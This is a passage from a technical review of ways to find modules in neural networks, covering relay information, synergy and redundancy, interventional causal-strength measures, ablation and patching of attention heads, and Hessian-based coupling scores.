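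Shaker and colleagues suggest dividing a layer into a fixed number of groups in a way that minimizes the total information shared between pairs of groups. Their experiments provide little evidence about whether this finds real modules. They trained networks on ten tasks in turn and used the groups to decide how strongly to protect old weights from change. The main experiments grouped neurons by connections instead of by shared information, and random groups did about as well, with retained accuracy within 0.6 percentage points on all four datasets. In a small test that included information-based groups, even randomly chosen groups seemed to become more independent during training, so the training method may have created modules that were not there before.

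### Relay information

A more direct attempt to find modules comes from Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*. They looked for the hidden neurons that carry information about each handwritten digit from a network's input to its output. A neuron can know which digit is in the image without affecting the answer, so its information about the input is not enough. They therefore defined relay information as

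I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0) = I(X_in; X_out | Y_0) − I(X_in; X_out | Y_R, Y_0)

Here X_in is the correct digit, X_out is the network's answer, Y_R is the set of neurons under test and Y_0 contains the other hidden neurons. The formula measures how much of the agreement between the correct digit and the answer remains once we know Y_0 but disappears once we also know Y_R. To study a single digit, they replaced X_in and X_out with variables for that digit alone.

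In the two-track network with w = 0, x1 as the input and y1 as the output, the relay information of b given c is 0.469 bits, while that of c given b is zero. The measure correctly identifies b as the relay, although c shares 0.531 bits with y1. However, it attributes to b only 0.469 of the 1 bit that b transmits, because c also holds the rest. If the inputs always matched, b and c would both score zero, even though forcing b to a different value would still change y1.

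#### The search and the control network

Hintze and Adami's network had 784 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. They converted each hidden activation to 0 or 1 by dividing the neuron's values into two clusters. A median split would have been simpler but would have made every neuron look as informative as possible. Twenty binary neurons have about a million possible states, far more than the 60,000 training images could cover. But the measured entropy of the hidden layer was 3.32 bits, equivalent to about ten equally likely states, so undersampling was probably not a serious problem.

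There are also about a million ways to choose the set Y_R, so they used a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead. It starts with all 20 neurons in Y_R and tests the removal of each one. It then moves into Y_0 the neuron whose removal reduces relay information the least, and repeats until one neuron is left in Y_R. This took 30 seconds, compared with 24 hours for testing every set. Fewer than 0.9% of the possible sets carried more information than the ones it found.

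To check the method, they built a network whose modules they already knew. For each of the ten digits, they trained a small network with two hidden neurons to recognise that digit. They then joined the ten into a single network with 20 hidden neurons, without further training. Apart from some sampling noise, the method identified the correct pair of neurons for each digit.

Hintze and Adami found no such pattern in the network trained on all ten digits at once. Information about each digit was spread over all the hidden neurons, and many neurons that relayed it were not essential, which suggests that others held the same information. They conclude that ordinary training did not produce a modular structure. This result may depend partly on their choice of units. Their neurons used a function similar to tanh, and Saha and colleagues' tanh networks looked modular mainly along directions other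 than individual neurons.

#### Whether relay information predicts damage

Hintze and Adami then knocked out sets of neurons by fixing their activations at zero. Larger sets tend to carry more information and to cause more damage when knocked out, so they used a regression on both relay information and set size. They report that relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the joined network and at least 45% in the ordinary one, and that it predicted damage much better than size did in both. However, the sets overlap heavily, so they are not independent observations, and the very strong statistical significance reported is probably exaggerated. Relay information is clearly related to function, but the relationship is weaker in the ordinary network, which is the kind where one would need to search for modules.

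#### Redundant sets

The greedy algorithm can go wrong when neurons duplicate one another. If two neurons are copies, removing either loses no information, but the remaining one may then be essential. Hintze and Adami describe a harder case, in which three neurons relay a piece of information and two others relay the same information independently. Once only these five remain in Y_R, none of them seems necessary. If the algorithm removes one of the three, the pair becomes the module, and if it removes one of the pair, the three become the module. Exploring every such choice would solve the problem but take much longer. Hintze and Adami did not try this because they expected redundant sets to be uncommon, although their results suggest that redundancy was common in the ordinary network.

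Neurons can also be informative only in combination, in which case removing any one of them destroys all the information the set carries. The neurons removed afterwards seem to contribute nothing, so Hintze and Adami scored each neuron by the total information lost up to and including its removal.

### Redundancy and synergy

Information theorists call these two cases redundancy and synergy. Redundant information is available from each of several units separately, while synergistic information is available only from the units together. Suppose a variable is 1 if two fair coins differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the variable, but together they determine it. Each pair among the three shares 0 bits, so a graph built from pairwise mutual information would have no edges, even though the multi-information of all three is 1 bit.

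Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a way to separate these kinds of information. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y:

- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic
- I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁
- I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

These three equations have four unknowns, so we have to define one of the quantities separately. A common choice is to set the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). In the two-track network with w = 0, this gives a sensible breakdown of the information that b and c carry about y1: 0.531 redundant bits, 0.469 bits unique to b, and no synergy.

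But the same rule gives a strange result for y2 when w = 0.1. Since y2 determines both b and c exactly, each of them shares 1 bit with it, and together they share 1.469 bits. The rule therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, nothing unique to either neuron and 0.469 bits of synergy. A more natural rule would count only the 0.531 bits that b and c share with each other as redundant, which would leave 0.469 unique bits for each neuron and no synergy. As Riedl and Rosas note, theorists have proposed many definitions of redundancy, and some of the properties they want from it are incompatible. The full decomposition also becomes impractical with six or more sources.

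A simpler measure, O-information, gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy:

Ω = Σ TC(all variables except Xⱼ) − (n − 2) TC(all variables)

It is positive when redundancy dominates, as with three copies of a coin (+1), and negative when synergy dominates, as in the example with two coins (−1). *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) proves that synergy can't dominate if each variable depends directly on at most one other. Synergy can dominate when several independent variables combine to determine another. Neural networks have both patterns, since a neuron usually combines many inputs and feeds many other neurons.

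Liardi and colleagues also fitted models that allow only pairwise interactions to data with more complex interactions. The models consistently underestimated synergy, and the error grew with the number of variables. The data came from randomly generated distributions, and the researchers do not know whether large real systems are as synergistic. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that pairwise measurements can reveal every group of units that works together.

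#### Attention heads in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy and redundancy in several families of language models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen. They recorded the size of each attention head's output while a model generated 100 tokens, then calculated how much redundant and synergistic information each pair of heads carried from one token to the next. In one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads. Experts are subnetworks, and the model uses only a few of them at a time.

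Synergy was relatively high in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. This pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. In every model, the graph built from the redundancy measurements was more modular than the one built from the synergy measurements, so a search for clusters of heads would give different results depending on whether it used synergy or redundancy.

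They also tested the ranking by intervention. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than removing heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on maths problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy least, as expected if redundant heads can replace one another. But the random heads came from the whole model, while the synergistic ones were concentrated in the middle layers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of synergy from that of being in a middle layer.

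The measurements are also crude. They reduce each head's output to its size, a single number that omits most of what the head conveys, and they leave out the feedforward layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Measures of synergy and redundancy are as open to confounding as mutual information is. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) shows that variables that don't interact can become redundant by responding to the same changing environment, and can also become synergistic if the strength of their response varies over time. The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) also notes that synergy in the data does not imply a mechanism that combines several variables. All the heads in a language model respond to the same text, so some clusters in the redundancy graph may consist of heads that react to the same words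 without exchanging information.

Other recent work groups neurons without relying on shared information. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), for example, links neurons that repeatedly receive credit for the same predictions, then tests each group by ablation.

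## Measuring the effect of one component on another by intervention

If b and c receive related inputs, their activations agree whether or not either affects the other. To find out how much b affects another unit, one has to change b and leave the inputs alone. Mutual information depends on P(c|b), the distribution of unit C on inputs where B happens to take the value b. Interventional information replaces this with P(c|do(b)), the distribution of C when someone sets B to b on every input:

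I(B→C) = Σ P(b) P(c|do(b)) log₂ [P(c|do(b)) / P*(c)]

The sum covers all values of b and c, and P*(c) is the average of P(c|do(b)) over the values of b, weighted by P(b). These weights are the frequencies with which B takes each value in ordinary runs, so the values stay normal but no longer depend on the input. The measurement takes three steps:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record B's activations.
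2. Run it again, but on each input give B the activation it had on another input, chosen at random.
3. Calculate the mutual information between the inserted values and C's responses.

Intervention deals with the example of prime factors from the last section, where conditioning on the number hid the first module's work. If we give the second module the factors of a different number, its output changes, so we credit the first module with finding the original number's factors.

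If the denominator used C's ordinary distribution instead of P*(c), the calculated flow from b to y2 in the two-track network with w = 0.1 would be 1.74 bits, although b can hold only 1 bit. The excess arises because shuffling b makes rare combinations of b and c common.

### Bits and effect sizes

The table compares three measures of the link from b to y2 in the two-track network. The effect size is the change in y2 when b goes from 0 to 1.

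| Link | Mutual information (bits) | Interventional information (bits) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| w = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| w = 0.1, y2 rounded to a whole number | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| w = 1 | 0.900 | 0.5 | 1 |

With w = 0, setting b does not change y2, so the interventional information is zero. With w = 0.1, b can be recovered exactly from y2, so the link transmits a full bit even though y2 changes by only 0.1. Rounding y2 to a whole number removes this difference and reduces the information to zero.

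In the last row, where w = 1, the effect is ten times larger but the link transmits half as much information, because y2 = 1 can now mean either that b is 1 and c is 0 or the reverse.

Interventional information measures how well someone could work out b's setting from y2, while the effect size measures how far y2 moves. Rescaling y2 therefore changes the effect size but not the information. To decide whether a small effect counts, we have to specify how precisely the rest of the network, or the user, can read y2. We can do this by binning y2 or by adding noise to it. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a link of w = 0.1 transmits about 0.16 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it transmits almost the full bit.

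In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) derived a formula that makes the trade-off explicit for linear systems with independent Gaussian inputs. A connection of weight α from X to Y then has strength

½ log₂(1 + α² Var(X) / Var(noise))

If X has a variance of 1 and α is 0.1, the strength is 0.5 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.007 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Without noise, the strength is infinite. Intervening therefore removes confounding, but information between continuous activations is still hard to measure.

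### Setting units and cutting connections

Interventional information is a special case of an older measure. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) defined the information flow from A to B while a third set of variables, S, is also held at chosen values. This flow is the total effect of A on B, by every route, if S is empty, and the direct effect if S contains every variable except A and B.

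The total flow between two components can differ greatly from the flow measured while a third is held fixed, and blocking a route in this way can increase the flow. In one of their examples, W is a coin toss, X and Y both copy W, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ. X and Y never differ in ordinary runs, so Z is always 0 and the total flow from W to Z is zero. But if an experimenter holds Y fixed, Z depends on W through X, and the flow is 1 bit.

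Another of their examples shows why ordinary runs aren't enough to measure one component's effect on another. X and Y again copy the same coin flip. In one version Z always copies X, and in the other Z copies X only when X and Y agree and is random otherwise. X and Y always agree in ordinary runs, so the two versions behave identically. But with Y held fixed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second.

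Janzing and colleagues started from the properties that a measure of causal strength should have. They proposed five:

- If a set of connections has zero strength, a causal graph without those connections is still consistent with the data.
- If X affects Y and nothing else is involved, the strength is their mutual information.
- The strength of a connection into Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed.
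- The strength is at least the information that X and Y share once the other direct causes of Y are known.
- If a set of connections has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

They do not insist that every reasonable measure satisfy all five, but they show that information flow fails in some simple cases. Suppose Z is a coin toss, and Y is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 otherwise. If X is an independent coin toss, setting X leaves Y just as random as before, so the total flow is zero even though Y depends on X. Holding Z fixed solves this, but if X is a copy of Z, fixing Z also fixes X, and the flow is zero again. This arrangement, in which Z reaches Y both directly and through X, is common in transformers, where the residual stream carries each layer's output past the next layer as well as into it.

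Their own measure cuts the connection from X to Y and leaves X itself alone. Y then receives a shuffled version of X, while every other unit still receives the real one. The strength is the relative entropy between the ordinary distribution P and the distribution after the cut:

D(P‖P_cut) = Σ P log₂(P / P_cut)

This gives 1 bit whether X is an independent coin or a copy of Z. In the two-track network with w = 0.1, it also gives 1 bit for the connection from b to y2. Once c is known, b and y2 share only 0.469 bits of information, because c already predicts b fairly well.

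Cutting connections can also be used to score a partition, because the strengths of connections into different units add up, as Janzing and colleagues prove. With w = 0.1, dividing the two-track network into its tracks cuts only the link from b to y2, which has a strength of 1 bit. If we swap b and c between the groups, four connections cross the boundary, with a total strength of 4 bits, so the score correctly favors the division into tracks. However, the link accounts for one of the network's five bits, even though it has only 2.4% of the total weight. Someone who regards the tracks as nearly separate would need to add noise or use effect sizes for the score to reflect that.

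A total in bits can also exceed the amount of distinct information that crosses a boundary. If one unit sends the same fair coin toss to ten others, the total strength is 10 bits, although only 1 bit is distinct. The measure also doesn't depend on where the information came from. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) contrasts it with a measure that counts only what a variable adds to the information it inherits. Under that stricter measure, b contributes nothing to y1 because it only passes on x1. Relaying a signal across a boundary is also a form of interaction, which is a reason to prefer the original measure for finding modules.

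### Which values to set

Drawing b from its usual distribution measures the influence it normally has. Giving each value equal weight, or choosing the weights that maximise the information, measures the influence b could have. If b were 1 on only 1% of inputs, it would send 0.08 bits to y1 under its usual distribution and 1 bit under equal weights. Janzing and colleagues prefer the usual distribution, partly because data on rare values are sparse. But a module that detects a rare emergency would then appear almost disconnected from the module that responds to it.

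Many experiments set a unit to one value instead of drawing values from a distribution. One option is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. Alternatives include the unit's average, its value on another input, and the constant that harms performance least. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes a unit's average contribution from its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The neuron in the earlier example has a constant activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 5. Setting it to zero removes 15 from the next neuron's sum and could do great damage, but setting it to its average changes nothing. Its interventional information is also zero, which is the better answer to whether the neuron carries a signal.

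An average can also be a value the component never takes, as with b, whose average is 0.5. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly uses activations from altered prompts, since both zeros and averages can put a network into states it never normally enters. It also repeats the test with zeros and averages on a 32-billion-parameter model. With averages, ablating the most important 0.1% of neurons for a domain lowered accuracy in that domain by 6.2 points in one case and 8.0 in another, while accuracy on other domains fell by 0.6 points in both cases. This large contrast does not seem to depend on the exact replacement value.

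Where one intervenes can matter even more. A natural way to remove an attention head is to set part of the attention layer's output to zero, but the layer has already mixed its heads together by then. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this with setting the head to zero before the mixing, on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

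Any sufficiently large disturbance may do damage, so *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation with other changes of the same size at the same place. Only the difference between their effects is evidence about the removed component in particular.

Shuffling can create abnormal combinations of values even if each unit's value is normal. In the two-track network, b and c differ on 10% of inputs, but on 50% once we shuffle b. If the inputs always matched, b and c would never normally differ, and a nonlinear network might respond in ways it never otherwise would when shuffling makes them differ. Some abnormal combinations are unavoidable, because we can't tell the effects of b and c apart unless b and c sometimes differ. The benefit of shuffling is that we still measure 1 bit from b to y1 when the inputs always match, even though b's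 relay information would be zero.

### Backups and joint effects

Interventions on one component at a time can miss effects that depend on several. In Janzing and colleagues' example of an error-correcting code, three units copy the same coin toss, and an output takes their majority value. Cutting any one connection changes nothing, so each has a strength of 0 bits. Cutting two gives 0.415 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. Individual strengths can also add up to more than the joint strength. When an output indicates whether two copies of a coin toss differ, each connection has a strength of 1 bit, and the two together also have a strength of 1 bit.

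Language models also contain backup components that compensate when the main ones are removed. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", mainly because of three attention heads called name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, which is normally 2.57. Removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

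Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup can be impossible to detect in the intact model. Two heads can have the same activations, the same output derivatives and no effect when removed singly, yet one takes over when the main heads fail and the other does nothing. No score based on these measurements can distinguish them. Their solution is to remove the main heads first and see whose removal then matters more than before:

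score of head u = effect of removing u without the main heads − effect of removing u with them present

This method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model and 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 40% when the first step was to remove other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not just reacting to damage in general. However, it requires someone to name the main heads in advance.

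Interactions also affect the results of activation patching, a common method that copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. One can insert a head's activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and measure how much performance drops, or restore the head's original activation in a run on the altered prompt and measure how much performance returns. If either of two heads is enough to produce an output, replacing one head's activation in the original run doesn't reduce performance, but restoring one in the altered run recovers it fully. If the output needs both heads, replacing one eliminates performance, and restoring only one recovers none of it.

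Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the drop minus the recovery equals the interaction between the head and the routes around it. If full performance is 1, the interaction is −1 when either of two heads is enough and +1 when both are necessary. They ranked attention heads by drop and by recovery and compared the rankings. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. It was as low as 0.15 on the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 medium, and as low as 0.10 on a year-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. Whether one head ranks as more important than another may therefore depend on the direction of patching.

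The interaction is zero if later layers add the effect of the head to the effect of everything else. Researchers check such methods on artificial transformers that a compiler builds from short programs. In 99 of 129 of these transformers, every interaction was practically zero, so a method can do well on them and still fail on trained networks. In GPT-2 small, for example, patching all 144 heads reduced performance on the names task less than patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit, so some of the other heads must have been lowering performance.

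A missing edge in an interaction graph is weak evidence that two components do not interact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly concludes that when a network stores information redundantly, an ablation with no effect does not show that the component is unimportant. Testing every set of components would settle the question, but n components have 2ⁿ sets, which is too many to test even for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

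### Averaging over sets of components

A method from October 2026 looks for joint effects without testing every set. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) define the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE. They patch a set of components M and also hold some later components, called witnesses, at the values they had in the original run, so that they cannot compensate. The effect is

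Y(original prompt, W held) − Y(original prompt, M patched, W held)

where Y is the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one. WISE is the average of this effect over many choices of M and W.

The idea of holding some facts fixed during an intervention comes from a puzzle in philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle survives without her throw. Facts held fixed in this way are called witnesses. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the backup heads an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14. With witnesses included, the main name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backup heads.

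Witnesses help with backups that react to a failure, but not with the majority vote, because the other two copies would give the right answer without changing. Patching several components at once handles that case, which is why the method averages over sets of components.

Computing the average would still take too many runs in a large model, so a program called JuntaLearner is trained to find the sets of heads that matter. It gives each head an adjustable score, draws sets that favour high-scoring heads, and raises the scores of heads whose sets have large effects. In GPT-2 small, it starts with sets of 20 heads, which can reveal joint effects, and works down to single heads, which helps identify the heads responsible.

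They tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks that included the names task and two-digit addition. They judged each ranking of heads in three ways:

- **Removal:** how much performance falls when one patches the top heads.
- **Retention:** how much performance remains when one patches all the other heads.
- **Specificity:** the removal effect minus the average damage to other tasks.

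The table shows averages over the 15 combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small sets of heads. Higher is better.

| Method | Removal | Retention | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, another learned ranking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

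With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was hardly better than patching heads one at a time. The tuned version did better, but the comparison favours it because its settings were picked for the highest score on each measure in each case. Witnesses helped less than the GPT-2 example suggests. None of the three standard settings used them, and holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved specificity but worsened removal and retention. Working down from large sets helped more, improving the estimated scores on every model compared with training on single heads throughout.

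The clearest advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task, training took 14 to 16 minutes on Llama, while patching its 1,024 heads separately took 97 minutes. Training was slower than patching on the two smaller models.

Matryoshka Attribution, which trains on retention, did nearly as well as JuntaLearner on retention but much worse on removal. The heads that can sustain performance on a task are therefore not always the ones whose removal destroys it, so a definition of a module has to specify which of the two sets it means.

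### Recording the effects of groups

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) represents the effects of groups of neurons with directed simplicial complexes, which extend graphs with connections among three or more neurons. Each connection, called a simplex, consists of a set of neurons to suppress and a target neuron that responds. An ordinary graph can't represent these group effects because each edge joins only two nodes. Even a good ranking of heads doesn't show which groups act on which units.

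Bleher also avoids the abnormal states that come from setting neurons to zero. His method changes the network's input as little as possible at each step so that the chosen group's activations fall together to zero. The other neurons respond normally to the new input. If the target's activation changes by more than a small margin across 128 inputs, the method adds the simplex. It starts with single neurons and tests a larger group only if all the smaller connections within it are already present.

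He applied the method to small networks that classify points in a plane by quadrant. One had weights set by hand. Four of its neurons each detected whether a coordinate was positive or negative, and four more combined these signals. For each quadrant, the method found ten connections between pairs of neurons and four among groups of three. The connections that appeared first, after the least suppression, joined the quadrant's neuron to the two detectors it relies on.

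However, those connections ran in both directions, even though a later neuron can't affect an earlier one in such a network. The method suppresses the later neuron by changing the input, which also changes the detectors. Because it keeps every state natural, it brings back some of the confounding that interventions are meant to remove. In the handcrafted networks, only a third to a half of the pairwise connections joined neurons where one feeds directly into the other.

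The evidence that larger simplices represent joint effects is weak. The test measures whether suppressing a group has an effect, but not whether that effect exceeds what suppressing its members separately would produce. It can also miss joint effects. In the handcrafted network, the neuron for the upper right quadrant responds when both coordinates are positive, but the neuron's two detectors were never tested as a group because no connection had been found between them.

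Trained networks had up to 365 simplices, compared with at most 23 in the handcrafted ones. This difference may not mean that training creates complex groups, because networks with random weights gave complexes of similar size to the trained ones. In one of the two architectures, 5 of the 12 complexes from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. The number of candidates rises steeply with the number of neurons and the size of the groups, and Bleher has so far tested the method only on networks with seven or eight hidden neurons.

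## Measuring interaction with gradients and the Hessian

Measuring effects with derivatives takes less compute than using interventions. One backward pass, already used in training, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every activation. But each first derivative describes the effect of a single unit, so it does not measure interaction between two or more units.

*Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems* (Lipson, 2007) suggests using second derivatives to measure how pairs of elements interact. The first derivative measures how much a system's function depends on one part, and the second derivative measures how much that dependence changes with another element. If the dependence changes when something outside the part changes, the part does not perform its function alone, so it is less modular. Modules are then groups of elements with large second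 derivatives within each group and small ones between groups.

The same test works on a network's inputs. *H-Sets* (2026) uses second derivatives to find pairs of image features that jointly affect a classifier's answer, then builds larger sets from those pairs.

### Scores for pairs of units

Lipson took derivatives with respect to pairs of parameters. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, instead took them with respect to the activations of hidden units. Two of their scores for units i and j are:

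- **Activation Hessian:** the average over inputs of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the loss and hᵢ is the activation of unit i.
- **Output sensitivity:** the average over inputs of Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂hⱼ), where the yₖ are the outputs. It is large when changes in the two units move the same outputs.

They average each pair's scores over inputs before dropping the sign, so a pair whose interaction is positive on half the inputs and equally negative on the other half scores zero.

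For the two-track network, let the loss be half the squared error, L = ½[(y1 − t1)² + (y2 − t2)²], where t1 and t2 are the correct outputs. The half removes the factor of 2 that appeared in the first section. The activation Hessian is then

| | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1 + w² | w |
| c | w | 1 |

Output sensitivity gives the same table, because both outputs depend linearly on b and c. When w = 0, the table splits into one block per track, and any other value joins the blocks. Lange and colleagues put the off-diagonal entry on a common scale by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two diagonal entries. This gives w/√(1 + w²), or about 0.0995 when w = 0.1.

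Unlike connection weights, this normalised coupling doesn't change when a unit is rescaled. If we multiply b's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the raw entry falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the coupling stays at 0.0995.

### Units that share an output

Now suppose b and c feed a single output, y = b + c, and the loss is ½(y − t)². All four entries of the Hessian are 1, so the normalised coupling is also 1, yet neither neuron affects the other.

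The coupling arises because each neuron can make up for the other's error. If the correct answer is 1, raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0 when c is 0, but raises it from 0 to 0.5 when c is already 1. So b's effect on the loss depends on c, although its effect on y is always the same. Under Lipson's criterion, b and c are therefore separate if we take the system's function to be its output, but as strongly coupled as two copies of one neuron if we take it to be the loss.

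The two-track network has a milder version of this problem. If we add the outputs to the list of units, the coupling between b and y2 at w = 0.1 is 0.0995, the same as between b and c, even though b affects y2 but not c. A large entry can mean that one unit feeds another or that both feed something later. Shared downstream targets must be a very common cause of large entries in a transformer, where most components add to the same residual stream.

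Whether this is a fault depends on what the modules are for. Someone who wants to retrain one part without changing the rest has a reason to keep b and c together, since the best change to one depends on the other, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who wants to trace the flow of information.

### Upstream and downstream clusters

Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether different scores lead to the same modules. The activation Hessian and output sensitivity are downstream measures, because they describe what units do to the output. The researchers compared them with two upstream measures, which describe what drives the units:

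- **Covariance:** how far two activations rise and fall together across inputs.
- **Input sensitivity:** the average over inputs of Σₘ (∂hᵢ/∂xₘ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₘ), which is large when the same small changes to the input move both units.

Counting the versions with and without normalisation, there were eight measures. The table gives the normalised versions for the two-track network. The last column is for u and v, the hidden neurons after the 45-degree rotation described earlier.

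| Measure | b and c, w = 0 | b and c, w = 0.1 | u and v, w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Input sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output sensitivity | 0 | 0.0995 | 0 |
| Activation Hessian | 0 | 0.0995 | 0 |

Covariance has the same weakness as mutual information, since the 0.8 comes entirely from the matching inputs. In the last column, u and v look perfectly separate by all four measures, although each mixes both tracks. We can see the mixing only if we also measure couplings between layers, because u has a coupling of 0.71 with each output. Lange and colleagues clustered each hidden layer separately, so they could not have detected this kind of mixing.

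#### What happened in trained networks

In their first experiment, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. They ran each of 30 training settings nine times. The settings differed in the strength of an L2 penalty (on the squares of the weights), an L1 penalty (on their absolute sizes) or dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. The researchers discarded the 21 networks with accuracy below 80% and compared the remaining 249 with 500 untrained networks. For each layer and each measure, they searched for the clusters with the highest modularity score Q.

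They had made four predictions:

1. Dropout would spread each function over many neurons and lower Q.
2. The L2 penalty would have little effect.
3. The L1 penalty would raise Q by removing connections between subnetworks.
4. The eight measures would broadly agree.

All four were at least partly wrong. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The L2 penalty also raised Q, and the L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect.

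The number of clusters hardly changed as dropout increased, so the higher scores came from a sharper contrast between clusters. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes groups of neurons behave like near-copies, perhaps so that one can fill in when another is off. For example, suppose two neurons both copy x1 and y1 is their average. Their normalised score is 1 on all four measures, so they form a tight cluster, but they do nothing together that one could not do alone. A high Q can therefore reflect redundancy rather than cooperation between neurons.

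*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a related problem with the features that a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, finds in a language model. Cosine similarity mostly picked out features that respond to the same words and mean almost the same thing. A score for interaction picked out a broader range of relationships, and the researchers used it to sort 1,536 features into 73 clusters, including one of 17 features for the key objects in a sentence.

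Lange and colleagues repeated their experiment with wider networks (256 neurons per hidden layer) and deeper ones (five hidden layers). In the wider networks, dropout had a much smaller advantage over the penalties, and there was some evidence that the L1 penalty raised the downstream scores, as they had predicted. In the deeper networks, dropout raised the upstream scores most in early layers and the downstream scores most in late layers.

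#### Disagreement about which units belong together

The most important result is that the upstream and downstream measures produced very different clusters of neurons, although measures within each family usually produced similar ones. The same split appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

For example, an image classifier might have one neuron that detects wheels and another that detects windscreens. An upstream measure may separate them because they respond to different parts of a picture, but a downstream measure would group them because both are evidence for "car".

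Lange and colleagues checked whether the disagreement was an accident of the search, since very different divisions of a graph can have almost the same Q. They took the best clusters for one measure and calculated their Q on the graph for another. The clusters transferred well within each family and poorly between the two, which suggests that the graphs really differ.

Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas the agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training. Training also slightly increased the agreement between the two families. The researchers warn that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution, and that the families might agree better on tasks with more structure. Still, the results mean that defining a module as "units with similar functions" requires specifying whether a unit's function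 is determined by what drives it or by what it affects.

### Blocks in the weight Hessian

Lipson's original proposal, with parameters in place of activations, leads to the weight Hessian. In the two-track network, the Hessian entry for the weight from x1 to b and the weight from x2 to c is w multiplied by the average of x1·x2. When w = 0.1, this entry is 0.045, but it would be 0.025 if the inputs were independent. The weight Hessian therefore depends partly on correlations in the data, although this entry is still zero when w = 0.

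Researchers have found that the weight Hessians of many networks, including GPT-2, are nearly block-diagonal. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in networks with random weights, so it can appear without training, even though it looks like what Lipson's criterion requires of a modular system. One example network had 8 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, one for each class of image. Before training, its Hessian had 108 blocks, one for the weights into each hidden or output neuron.

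Part of the explanation is simple. With squared error, the weights into one output neuron have no effect on the error of another, so their entries are exactly zero. For two hidden neurons, i and j, the size of the entries relative to the diagonal blocks depends on

Σ v_ci v_cj / Σ v_ci²

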